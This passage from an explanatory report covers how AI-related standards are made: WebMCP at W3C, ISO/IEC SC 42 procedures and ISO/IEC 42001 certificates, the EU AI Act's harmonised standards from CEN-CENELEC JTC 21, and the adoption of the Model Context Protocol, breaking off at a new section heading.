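Companies are already using WebMCP while it is still a draft. Chrome and Edge offer it through *origin trials*, in which a website registers to test an unfinished feature with real visitors for a limited time. The unofficial guide *WebMCP* also lists ChatGPT's desktop app as supporting it. Southern (2026) reported in *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* that OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare were putting it into live products by late August. Dominic Farolino, a Google engineer who co-edits the draft, wrote in August that developers in Chrome's trial had registered tools through WebMCP's main interface about 172 million times. Each new page has to register its own tools, so this figure is not a count of websites. It also doesn't measure how often agents used the tools successfully.

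This much use does not make WebMCP a standard. The trials are appropriate, since W3C wants to see working implementations before it approves a Recommendation. But the draft changed a lot while companies were adopting it. *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* (Nabors, 2026) reports that the editors removed two functions in March, replaced a third weeks later, and moved the whole interface to a different part of the browser's programming model. A developer who followed an early draft would have had to rewrite their code.

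People still disagree about the basic design. The fullest record is W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), the public file of a review that began in June. Marcos Cáceres, a TAG member who also contributed to the critical position of the WebKit project, which develops Safari's browser engine, argued that WebMCP would split the web into one part for people and another for machines. Some members wanted the group to start with labels in a page's ordinary HTML, which could help people who use screen readers as well as agents. Farolino replied that many tasks, such as adding a layer in a picture editor, don't fit into a form. Yoav Weiss, who works on Shopify's storefronts, doubted that anyone could define all the necessary labels in advance.

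The two sides also disagreed about security. Farolino pointed out that an agent can already type private information into the wrong website without WebMCP, and that a web interface can't prevent this. Matthew Atkinson of the TAG accepted much of this but thought that building agents' access into the web before these problems are solved would make things worse. Farolino is probably right that most of these risks come from the agents, but that doesn't address the TAG's separate worry that site owners will build tools for agents and neglect the pages that people use.

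On 26 October the TAG published interim comments, which it said were not a resolution. It saw value in the proposal, listed concerns to address before WebMCP ships, and asked whether there was time to change the name. Its members had not reached consensus on how the concerns affected the web's architecture. The Community Group had asked for this review voluntarily. A Working Group would have to address such comments to advance the specification, and critics could file formal objections if they thought it had failed to do so.

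WebMCP is therefore still a proposal, though that may change. At the group's June meeting, Kostiainen said it was "in process of transitioning" to the Working Group, a move that required changing that group's charter (W3C, *WebML CG Teleconference*, 2026). By September, W3C staff were trying to set up a separate Working Group on how pages communicate with browser agents. In *Reflections from TPAC 2026*, an account of W3C's annual meeting in late October, de Vries (2026) reports "broad consensus" to form an Agentic Web Working Group.

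Agreeing to form a group does not mean agreeing on WebMCP. The new group would need a charter, which members would review, and could then adopt WebMCP, change it or start from another design. On 2 December Microsoft's *Expose site actions to AI agents with WebMCP* (2026) still described WebMCP as "a proposed web standard" in the Community Group and advised developers to keep a site's normal controls available. The first sign of a change in WebMCP's standing would be a First Public Working Draft from a Working Group, which would also bring it under W3C's patent policy.

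## ISO/IEC standards on AI from JTC 1/SC 42

SC 42 belongs to JTC 1, the joint committee of ISO and IEC for information technology. Its members are national bodies, such as ANSI in the United States, BSI in Britain and DIN in Germany, so individuals and companies cannot join it directly. ISO lists ANSI as SC 42's secretariat and Wael Diab as its chair until the end of 2027. More than 250 experts and representatives from over 35 countries attended SC 42's April 2026 plenary in Singapore, according to InDiplomacy (2026).

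A national body can join a committee as a *P-member*, which must vote and contribute to the work, or as an *O-member*, which observes and may comment. It can also choose not to join.

### How experts and companies get in

Working groups draft the standards, and P-members appoint most of the experts in these groups. An engineer who wants to help write an AI standard therefore normally joins the national committee that follows SC 42, which may charge a fee, and asks it for a nomination. An engineer without a nomination can attend at most two meetings, as an invited guest. Experts are supposed to give their own views, not their country's, but the national bodies hold the votes.

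Companies have no vote at the international level, but a multinational can have employees on several national committees at once. Some organisations take part as *liaisons*. A category A liaison can propose new standards and appoint experts but cannot vote. SC 42's category A liaisons include Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and MLCommons, which runs AI benchmarks. The European Parliament has the more limited category C status, which admits it only to working groups.

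### From proposal to publication

A new edition of the ISO/IEC Directives took effect on 5 October 2026. For the first time, ISO, IEC and JTC 1 follow the same procedure.

| Document | Who decides whether it moves on | Time for votes or comments |
|---|---|---|
| New work item proposal (NP) | Two-thirds of the P-members voting | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it |
| Working draft (WD) | The working group's experts, by consensus | No fixed period |
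| Committee draft (CD) | The chair, who judges whether P-members have reached consensus | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Draft International Standard (DIS) | All national bodies, by the double test below | 12 weeks |
| Final draft (FDIS) | All national bodies, by the same test | 6 weeks |
| International Standard | The Geneva office publishes the approved text | Within 6 weeks |

A proposal also needs people to do the work, so in a committee with 17 or more P-members, at least five of those voting in favour must nominate experts.

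The DIS and FDIS ballots are open to every national body, including those not members of SC 42. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from P-members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments don't count.

The second condition is often the harder one to meet. If 30 P-members vote and no other country does, eight votes against block the draft, even though 22 in favour is 73%. If ten countries from outside the committee also vote in favour, the same eight votes are only a fifth of the total, and the draft passes. Countries that took no part in the drafting can therefore decide the result.

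ISO usually gives about three years as the time from proposal to publication. Formal votes and comment periods take only 38 weeks of that at their standard lengths. They can take as little as 20 weeks if the chair shortens the first ballot and skips the committee draft, and the Draft International Standard (DIS) passes without technical changes, so that no Final Draft International Standard (FDIS) is needed. Most of the remaining time goes into drafting and answering comments, every one of which needs a response from the committee. ISO's Geneva office now cancels any project that has not reached the final vote within 36 months, though an International Standard can get one extension of up to a year.

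A project gets its number long before it becomes a standard, so the abbreviations matter to anyone citing these documents. "ISO/IEC DIS" before a number means a draft that national bodies are still voting on. In April 2026 Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, on testing generative AI through benchmarks and *red teaming*, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. InDiplomacy reported that Singapore had introduced "a new international standard", but called the same document a proposal in the next sentence. It was a proposal that SC 42 had not yet discussed.

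### Lighter publications with the same logo

ISO and IEC also publish documents that need less agreement than an International Standard.

| Publication | Purpose | Agreement needed | Maximum life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical Specification (TS) | Subjects still developing, or drafts that could not become standards | Two-thirds of the P-members voting | No fixed limit |
| Publicly Available Specification (PAS) | Urgent market needs | A simple majority of the P-members voting | Six years |
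| Technical Report (TR) | Information only | A simple majority of the P-members voting | No fixed limit |
| International Workshop Agreement (IWA) | Agreement among the participants in a workshop | Consensus of the participants, as judged by the workshop's chair | Six years |

Only the responsible committee's P-members vote on the first three, so other countries have no say.

A Technical Specification can contain requirements, and the threshold for approving one is still fairly high. An example from SC 42 is ISO/IEC TS 4213, on measuring how well AI systems classify things. A Technical Report cannot contain requirements or even recommendations, so it makes no sense to claim to "comply" with one. SC 42's first publication on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, is a Technical Report.

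A PAS needs much less agreement. It can contain requirements, and a committee can use it to adopt a document that an outside organisation has already published. The only compulsory stage is an eight-week ballot, which the chair can start without a committee vote. If 30 countries voted, 16 could approve an outside specification for publication under the ISO/IEC logo, but a 16 to 14 vote would hardly show "general agreement" in the sense of Guide 2. Other ISO committees also publish PAS documents on AI. ISO (2026) listed a proposed PAS 8800-1, on definitions for AI safety in road vehicles, among its new projects in February.

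An International Workshop Agreement (IWA) involves no national vote. Any organisation can register for the workshop without going through its national body, and the agreement is published without further review unless someone appeals within eight weeks. The workshop must be "truly international", but the Directives define this only as attendance from more than one country. Competing agreements on the same subject are allowed. An IWA is therefore mainly evidence of what its listed participants agreed to.

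### The fast track and Office Open XML

JTC 1 has long had shortcuts for specifications that someone else has already written. Under the *fast track*, a P-member or category A liaison could send an existing standard straight to the DIS ballot. Under *PAS transposition*, an organisation that JTC 1 had approved as a submitter could do the same with its own specifications. A successful transposition produced a full International Standard, not a PAS. The OpenDocument format for office files became ISO/IEC 26300 this way in 2006.

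The best-known dispute about the fast track concerned OpenDocument's rival, Office Open XML, the file format of Microsoft Word, Excel and PowerPoint. The industry consortium Ecma International approved Microsoft's specification, about 6,000 pages long, in December 2006 and submitted it to JTC 1. In the ballot that closed in September 2007, 53% of the P-members voting were in favour, and 26% of all votes were against. The draft failed both conditions for approval, though it missed the second only narrowly.

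Under the rules at the time, the draft could still be approved. Delegates met in Geneva for five days in February 2008 to settle about a thousand proposed changes, and decided most of them in a single block vote. National bodies then had a month to change their votes. Support among P-members rose to 75%, opposition fell to 14%, and the draft passed.

Critics objected to the pace and accused Microsoft of packing national committees. In Sweden, many of Microsoft's partner companies joined the committee on the day of its vote, and the Swedish national body later annulled the result because of a voting irregularity. Supporters argued that a public standard was better than a private format for files already in wide use in offices. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, but ISO and IEC rejected the appeals and published the standard as ISO/IEC 29500 in November 2008.

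ISO/IEC 29500 is therefore an International Standard, but readers cannot tell from its number how little time the national bodies had to shape the text. The case also shows that national voting is vulnerable to a company that can bring enough allies into enough national committees to change an ISO/IEC result. The IETF tries to keep crowds from deciding outcomes by not counting votes.

### The new adoption process

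JTC 1 kept its own procedures in ISO/IEC's *Consolidated JTC 1 Supplement 2024* (2024) until this October. In a circular to its members, ISO (2026) announced a single *adoption process* to replace the fast track and PAS transposition.

An outside organisation can now apply to become a "Recognized Submitter", which requires approval from two-thirds of the P-members voting in an eight-week ballot. When it submits a specification, the P-members hold a four-week vote on whether to start, with the same threshold. If they approve, the document goes to the normal DIS ballot. The committee's secretariat, a P-member or a category A liaison can also propose a document from any source if its publisher agrees.

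The new process has no equivalent of the Geneva meeting. If the draft fails the DIS ballot, or passes but needs immediate technical changes, the accelerated process ends. The document can then go through the ordinary stages unless its owner has ruled this out in advance. Under these rules, the September 2007 ballot would have ended Office Open XML's fast track.

The trade-off is that national bodies can accept or reject an adopted text but can't improve it during the process. The ballots also take only 24 weeks in total, including the one to recognise the submitter. The Agentic AI Foundation could in principle seek an ISO/IEC number for the Model Context Protocol this way, but national bodies would have to approve the protocol without rewriting it.

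### Content Credentials, the nearest AI example

Content Credentials is the specification closest to AI that has used one of these shortcuts. It comes from C2PA, a coalition that includes Adobe, and gives a picture or video a signed record of its origin and edits, including whether AI made it.

In October 2022, C2PA's specification was one of six responses to a call for proposals on media authenticity from the JPEG committee, which develops image standards (JPEG, 2022). Such a response is only a contribution, which the committee can change or combine with others.

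C2PA's specification also entered the fast track in a different ISO committee. The Association for Information Science and Technology's notice *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information* explained that a positive vote would send the draft to publication. DIN's *Authenticity of information* lists the project under ISO's committee on document formats, which is outside JTC 1, so it would become an ISO standard, not an ISO/IEC one. The entry shows a draft from January 2025 but no published standard. Companies that cite "ISO 22144" should say whether they mean the draft.

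### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certificates

Companies mention ISO/IEC 42001 more often than any other SC 42 document. ISO published it in December 2023 after the usual development stages. It sets requirements for an *AI management system*, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work.

The organisation decides which of its activities the management system covers. It must then assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, choose measures to deal with them, check whether the measures work and correct what doesn't. An annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where data came from and giving staff a way to report concerns. An organisation can leave out a control if it explains why.

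Commercial certification bodies, not ISO, issue certificates after a two-stage audit. Auditors first review the organisation's documents, then use interviews and records to check whether it follows them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States, checks certification bodies. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets out what a certification body needs to certify organizations against ISO/IEC 42001, including auditors who understand AI. An unaccredited body can still sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, so buyers should look for the accreditation body's mark as well as the standard's number.

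Several large AI companies hold certificates. Anthropic announced its own in January 2025 and presented it as independent confirmation that it has a framework for identifying and reducing the risks of its AI systems. Amazon Web Services announced one in November 2024 that covered four named services, including Bedrock, which offers AI models from several developers. Both descriptions are fair if taken literally. Anthropic's certificate confirms that the company has a framework and follows it, and Amazon's did not cover its other AI products.

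Neither certificate means that a model is safe. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate and no limit on dangerous capabilities, and auditors don't have to test any model. Each organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two developers could hold identical certificates even if one accepts far more risk than the other.

Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a similar point about ISO/IEC 27001, the older management standard for information security. They write that it governs how a company manages security, whereas AI also needs standards for how a deployed model behaves. A model can respond differently to prompts that nobody tried before certification. They support ISO-style standards and propose a machine-readable label for each AI system, with measures of bias, energy use and data sources. ISO/IEC 42001 is the same type of standard as 27001, so the limitation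 applies to it too. A testing standard like the one Singapore proposed would address a model's behavior more directly.

A certificate shows that an outside auditor found named people responsible for AI risks and a working process for dealing with them, and that the auditor will return. A customer choosing between two suppliers can reasonably count this in a supplier's favour, but a regulator deciding whether a particular model is dangerous needs different evidence.

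### Criticisms of speed, cost and value judgements

Fort considers the ISO/IEC process too slow for AI. The committees also depend on their members for proposals and cannot set their own agenda. Fort describes three models for international cooperation on AI safety standards and rates the one based on SC 42's broad membership high on legitimacy but low on responsiveness and expertise.

The 2026 Directives partly respond to complaints about slow work, but the 36-month limit mainly causes slow projects to be cancelled rather than speeding them up. Under these rules, a project that entered SC 42's programme in mid-2026 could still reach its final vote in mid-2029, or a year later with an extension. Several generations of AI models will have been replaced by then. Committees can publish a PAS or a Technical Specification sooner, but with less agreement. Slowness matters less for terminology and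 management systems, which change more slowly than methods for testing models.

The second criticism is that most of the texts cost money, whereas anyone can read an RFC or a W3C Recommendation for free. In 2022 Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic bought fourteen AI standards for about $2,500, roughly $180 each. That price is small for a large AI developer, but it is an obstacle for a journalist, a small charity or a citizen who wants to know what a company's certificate requires. It also makes exaggerated claims about a standard harder to check.

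The usual defence of selling standards is that sales help pay for the work. Fort accepts that ISO and IEC earn money from their publications but thinks the model fails if standards are a public good. According to the Directives, national bodies' dues are the Geneva offices' main source of funding. But national bodies sell standards too, and many would have to replace that income if standards were free. Adopted documents are a partial exception to charging, because the original publisher keeps the copyright in its own version and can leave it online for free.

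The third criticism would apply even if the standards were free and quick to write. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) argues that many choices in AI regulation are about values, such as how much risk to people's health or welfare is acceptable in exchange for greater efficiency. Democracies settle such questions through law and politics. When governments leave them to technical standards bodies, private actors decide instead, which the paper calls a "democratic deficit". It proposes that governments set the required outcomes and license private regulators, whose services companies, including Clark's employer, would have to buy.

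Governments, consumer groups and trade unions can take part in ISO and IEC work, and national bodies must take account of all relevant interests in their countries. But the Directives leave each national body to decide how, and a seat in a working group is of little use to an organisation that cannot afford to send anyone. Industry groups have seats too. The TIC Council, which represents testing and certification companies, has the same category C status in SC 42 as the European Parliament, and its members can earn money from the resulting standards.

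ISO/IEC 42001 does not set an acceptable level of risk, so each company seeking certification sets its own. Governments can set stricter limits in law, and the EU has asked its own standards bodies for standards to support its AI Act instead of relying on ISO/IEC 42001 alone.

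## European standards for the AI Act from CEN-CENELEC JTC 21

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for *high-risk* AI systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. Providers must, among other things, manage risks, control the quality of their data and make human oversight possible. The Act leaves most of the technical detail to *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The EU has regulated products this way since 1985.

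JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, writes these standards for AI. Its procedure resembles that of ISO and IEC until publication. After that, the Commission reviews the standard and decides whether to cite it in the EU's Official Journal. Following a standard brings a legal advantage only if the standard is cited. A standard may therefore gain legal effect months after publication, or may never gain it if it fails the Commission's review.

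### From request to citation

| Step | Who decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standardisation request | The Commission; CEN and CENELEC can accept or refuse | A mandate to write the standard |
| Drafting | JTC 21's experts | A working draft |
| Public enquiry | National bodies, which collect comments and vote | Approval or rejection of the draft, marked "prEN" |
| Formal vote | National bodies, with weighted votes | Approval or rejection of the final text |
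| Publication | CEN and CENELEC | A European Standard, marked "EN" |
| Assessment | The Commission | A judgement on whether the standard meets the law's requirements |
| Citation in the Official Journal | The Commission | Presumption of conformity |

The European Commission sent CEN and CENELEC its first request for AI standards in May 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced it in 2025. In its published FAQ, the Commission lists ten subjects for the standards: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

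Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies, as they do in SC 42. Commission officials also attend, and seven had registered as "European Counsellors" by February 2026. The officials explain the law and point out problems, but they cannot vote and do not write the text.

During the enquiry, each national body presents the draft to the public in its own country, so access depends on the country. The German body, DIN, published the draft quality management standard on 20 February 2026, took comments until 20 April and charged at least €149.80 for a copy. The Greek body's website shows the text of the same draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025).

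A formal vote on the final text normally follows. Larger countries' votes count for more, unlike in ISO. Members must then adopt an approved standard unchanged as a national standard, so the same text appears in Germany as "DIN EN" and in Estonia as "EVS-EN". CEN and CENELEC have members in 34 countries, including Serbia and the United Kingdom, so an EN can be a national standard in a country where the AI Act does not apply.

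The Commission uses its own staff to assess AI standards, although it can hire outside consultants. The staff use a checklist to check, for example, whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether other people could reproduce the tests. In February 2025 about a dozen officials tried out the checklist on all of JTC 21's drafts. They found problems with the drafts' level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

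A member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a cited standard, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Withdrawal ends the citation's legal effect, but the EN can remain in the catalogues.

### Presumption of conformity

Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a high-risk system that follows a cited standard counts as meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers. The Commission describes this *presumption of conformity* as a shift in the burden of proof, because an authority that doubts the system's compliance must show that it breaks the law. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers, which an annex identifies by matching the standard's clauses to articles of the Act.

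Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a provider can show compliance in other ways. Johansen's *When the technical meets the political*, an account of how the EU's courts treat these standards, describes the alternatives as "often costly". The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, says following the standards can in practice be the only way to show compliance.

A standard can be called "harmonised" without having legal effect. The EU's standardisation regulation defines a harmonised standard as a European standard that a standards body has adopted at the Commission's request to support EU harmonisation law. The definition does not require citation in the Official Journal, so an EN can be a harmonised standard as soon as it is adopted but give no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it there. Many catalogues and companies, however, use "harmonised"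 only for cited standards. It is clearer to ask whether the Commission has cited the standard, and to look for the decision that does so.

### Common specifications

Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the Commission can write its own technical rules, called *common specifications*, if, for example, the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deal poorly with fundamental rights, and no suitable standard is likely to be cited in the Official Journal within a reasonable time. Following common specifications also gives a presumption of conformity. A provider that does not follow them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

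A common specification would have legal force without the agreement of the national bodies, so it would not be a consensus standard. The European Commission replied to the Ombudsman that it had no plans to develop common specifications at that stage. It was concerned about JTC 21's delays but preferred to support the committee and perhaps fill gaps with guidance. It would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment.

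### EN 18286, the first AI Act standard

EN 18286 specifies a *quality management system* for providers of AI systems, meaning the procedures a company uses to make sure its systems comply with the Act throughout their lives. The enquiry draft covers data management, suppliers, changes to a system, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. An annex describes how to consult affected people about their fundamental rights. The Commission asked for a new standard because it had found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, since its aims and concept of risk differ from the Act's.

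| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | Enquiry on prEN 18286 opens |
| 11 June 2026 | Formal vote closes |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard |
| By 30 July 2026 | Publication as EN 18286:2026 |
| 14 October 2026 | Citation in the Official Journal takes effect |

Online trackers disagree about the standard's status. iTeh Standards' June 2026 catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence*, lists it as "Not Harmonized" and not yet published. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists it as a harmonised standard in force since 14 October 2026.

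Both were right at the time. When the vote closed in June, the Commission had not cited the standard, and CEN-CENELEC expected a citation later in the year (*First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, 2026). The Commission has since cited EN 18286 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which Digital Policy Alert links to the Official Journal. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es. The June entry is therefore out of date, because EN 18286 is now a cited harmonised standard.

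The June entry is also confusing about the status of EN 18286. Its overview calls EN 18286 "a European standard", but its list of common questions calls it a draft. Its sample pages come from the October 2025 version, whose cover warns that the text "shall not be referred to as a European Standard". Someone who bought or quoted the sample text would be relying on a draft that members had not yet approved.

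CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) fairly presented the standard's publication at the end of July as a fundamental step towards regulatory compliance. But for about eleven weeks, until the citation, a company could follow the published standard fully and gain no presumption of conformity. The Estonian standards body EVS calls EN 18286 the first "harmonised" standard for the Act, which was true under the legal definition even before the citation.

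The European Commission's 2025 standardisation request summarises Article 40 as giving a presumption of conformity with the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which concern the AI systems themselves. The duty to have a quality management system is in Article 17, so it is unclear whether the presumption extends to it. Providers should check the citing decision and the Act as amended to see which duties EN 18286 covers. In any case, conforming to EN 18286 does not show that a system meets the requirements on accuracy or human oversight, for which the Commission has requested other standards.

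### prEN 18228, a draft on risk management

The risk management standard, prEN 18228, went to enquiry in May 2026, when EN 18286 was close to its final vote. The two have similar numbers and come from the same JTC 21 working group, but the "pr" prefix shows that prEN 18228 is a draft. Providers can use it to prepare, and many probably will, since risk management is one of the Act's central duties. But the Commission can't cite a draft, so complying with prEN 18228 carries no presumption of conformity, and providers would have to check their compliance again if the text changes.

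The two documents also depend on each other. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 referred readers to an annex of prEN 18228, then only a working draft, for more on fundamental rights. JTC 21 is writing its standards as a set but finishing them one at a time, so the first to appear can refer to texts that may still change. The IETF normally avoids this problem by holding back a document until the ones it depends on are ready.

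### The October 2025 shortcut

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee their committees, adopted what they called an exceptional and temporary package to speed up the AI standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two changes. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then receive them "for information and final comments". CEN and CENELEC could also publish a standard without a formal vote if the enquiry was positive.

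The boards wanted the standards available by the end of 2026 to support the Act. They argued that they had to balance timely delivery with inclusiveness and consensus, and noted that every draft would still go through a public enquiry. They had also consulted the organisations that represent consumers, trade unions, small firms and environmental groups in European standardisation.

The enquiry provides evidence of agreement, because national bodies from across Europe vote in it. Normally JTC 21 then revises the draft in response to the comments, and the national bodies vote on the result. The weakness of the shortcut is that JTC 21 deals with the comments in the next version, which it starts after publication. ISO also skips its last ballot in some cases, but only when the draft needs no technical changes. CEN and CENELEC can use the shortcut to publish a text that needs changes and make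 them later.

Guide 2's definition of consensus requires general agreement and an attempt to reconcile conflicting arguments. A standard published through the shortcut would meet the first condition much better than the second. It would fail the IETF's test of rough consensus, which requires a group to answer objections before proceeding. The Commission could also cite the first version while JTC 21 was still working on the comments, so objections could remain open after the text had gained legal effect. The Commission's assessment might catch the most serious problems, but it checks the text against the Act and does not settle disputes between experts.

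CEN and CENELEC seem to have held a formal vote on EN 18286 rather than use the shortcut. The iTeh entry records the "Closure of Vote" at the formal approval stage on 11 June 2026, more than seven months after the enquiry opened. The first AI Act standard therefore has a better claim to consensus than the October decision alone would suggest. The finished standards will all carry the same "EN" prefix, so readers of the later ones will need to check whether a formal vote took place.

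### New dates for high-risk systems

The delay in the standards has also delayed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which were due to start applying in August 2026, before most of the standards were ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these requirements. According to its opening recitals, late standards and late preparations by national authorities made the compliance burden heavier than expected.

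The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The delay means companies don't have to prove compliance without the tools lawmakers meant them to have. It also means that a slow private committee can affect when the law protects people.

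The new dates weaken the case for the shortcut. In October 2025 the boards were working towards requirements that would apply within ten months. They now have until late 2027 for the first group of systems, which should leave time for formal votes on most of the remaining standards. The standards have to be ready before then, however, because the Commission needs time to assess them and companies need time to put them into practice.

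### Two judgments on harmonised standards

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has made two rulings that explain why the drafting of these standards is a public concern.

The first, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), arose from an Irish dispute over crushed stone used in a building. The Court ruled that it could interpret the harmonised standard for the stone, which a private body had written, because a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal forms part of EU law. It reasoned partly that the Commission starts, monitors and supervises the development of such standards. Before the ruling, according to Johansen, people commonly saw them as a form of self-regulation that the courts could not review.

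The second ruling, *Public.Resource.Org*, concerned public access to standards. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards. The Commission refused, and a lower EU court upheld the refusal in July 2021. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that decision. It held that people must be able to find out what the law is, so there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards.

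The rulings apply to standards after citation. The Commission accepts that it must disclose a cited standard, but argues that a draft produces no legal effects and is therefore not part of EU law. By this argument, EN 18286 became part of EU law on 14 October and the Commission should now provide it on request, but the draft that DIN was selling in the spring was not covered. The 2024 ruling also does not order national bodies to stop selling standards, although free access through the Commission would give buyers less reason to pay.

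People can influence a standard only before it is final. Under the Commission's reading, the public has a right to access the text only after that point, and access during drafting depends on the standards bodies' own rules.

### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in the EU, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 about how the Commission supervises JTC 21. It wanted the committee's minutes, working documents and experts' employers to be made public, and consultants to disclose their clients. It also asked for a better balance of interests because it thought large technology companies dominated the work.

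The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September. Her 13 questions, in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, drew on both judgments. The Commission had told the group that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with *James Elliott*, which requires the Commission to monitor their work in detail.

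The Commission replied in February 2026 that the quotation was incomplete. It accepted responsibility for requesting, monitoring and assessing the standards, but not for drafting their technical content. It said that it held no information on the experts' employers. JTC 21's online platform, to which some Commission officials have access, shows only which national body appointed each expert. Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents stay within the participating organisations, and participants must not reveal who made a remark without that person's consent. These rules can help people speak freely, but they also make it harder for outsiders to tell when an argument comes from a company that would benefit from it.

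The Commission had no official statistics on the mix of experts in JTC 21. It cited a March 2025 questionnaire, according to which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half of the experts. This is weak evidence against the claim that industry dominates. The figure does not show civil society's share separately, and an "independent" expert may be a consultant with industry clients. It also counts people rather than the hours they can spend on drafting, and large companies can usually pay for more hours.

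There is better evidence that groups outside large industry have some influence. An organisation representing small businesses leads the working group responsible for both EN 18286 and prEN 18228. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads a task group on inclusiveness and coordinates a public newsletter, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU helps pay for this through grants for all standardisation work, not only AI, which average €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC. Even so, the Commission acknowledged that such organisations struggle with the length and cost of the process.

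The Commission rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21. Those rules require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude the AI providers whose technical knowledge JTC 21 needs. This is a good argument against banning conflicts of interest, but not against requiring their disclosure, since an AI company's engineer could name their employer and still take part.

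In the April letter *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), European Ombudsman Anjinho wrote that important issues remained. The Court had not decided whether the public interest might also require disclosing minutes or lists of participants, and Anjinho asked whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness.

On 25 November 2026, Anjinho found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of the standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. But Anjinho encouraged it to press the standards bodies for greater transparency and made several suggestions. The Ombudsman's news item two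 days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), led with this request, so readers who saw only its title could think the complaint had succeeded.

The suggestions are not binding, and the Commission considers the standards bodies responsible for their own internal rules. But the Commission writes the standardisation requests, and the current one for AI already requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have involved small firms and civil society. A future request could also ask them to publish the experts' affiliations.

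## Company specifications and wide use without formal agreement

A company can publish a specification without a last call, a ballot or a review by anyone else. If enough developers build on it, it can become common practice before any standards body has looked at it. This happened with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common format for connecting AI systems to outside tools. Its supporters often cite how many people use it as a reason to call it a standard.

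Wide use is good evidence that people who tried the specification found it workable. A vote can't establish that, and most of the OSI protocols that ISO approved never came into wide use. Wide use is also good evidence that other people's products depend on the text, so they would have to spend time and money if it changed.

Wide use doesn't show that the people a specification affects could object to it. Developers who adopt MCP take the whole text, often because their customers' software already uses it, so adoption figures don't show whether they disagree with particular clauses. Many affected people never choose whether to adopt it. If an AI agent reads a medical record through MCP, the patient has a stake in how the protocol handles permission but isn't counted in its downloads.

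Wide use does not show that a design is safe. Bucknall and colleagues cite a study of real-world MCP servers, which offer tools to AI systems. Of the servers that controlled access with Dynamic Client Registration, 96.6% had a flaw in it, and some flaws let attackers intercept authorisation codes.

### How MCP spread

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, and its rival OpenAI began supporting it across its own products in March 2025. When Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, the project counted 10,000 active servers and 97 million monthly downloads of its software development kits, the ready-made code for building on MCP (Model Context Protocol, 2025). ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot could all connect to those servers.

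The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project released a new version on 28 July 2026. That day, its blog reported close to half a billion downloads a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026), and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) said that MCP had passed 400 million monthly downloads and "has become the industry standard".

Download counts overstate the number of users because automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly. The behaviour of Anthropic's competitors is better evidence of wide use. Google, Microsoft and Amazon could all afford to promote their own formats, but their staff instead praised the July version and described how their products would use it.

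The July version also shows how much other firms depend on MCP. Previously, an AI application and a server began by exchanging messages and could then keep a session going. Now each request carries everything the server needs, so any copy of the server can answer it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes the new version as a break with the earlier standard. Developers had asked for the change, but those whose servers relied on session identifiers had to rewrite code. The advertising trade site PPC Land reported that firms in its industry were having to rebuild their servers because of it. With the same release, the project introduced a formal policy that any feature it plans to remove must keep working for at least twelve months.

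### Who decides what goes into MCP

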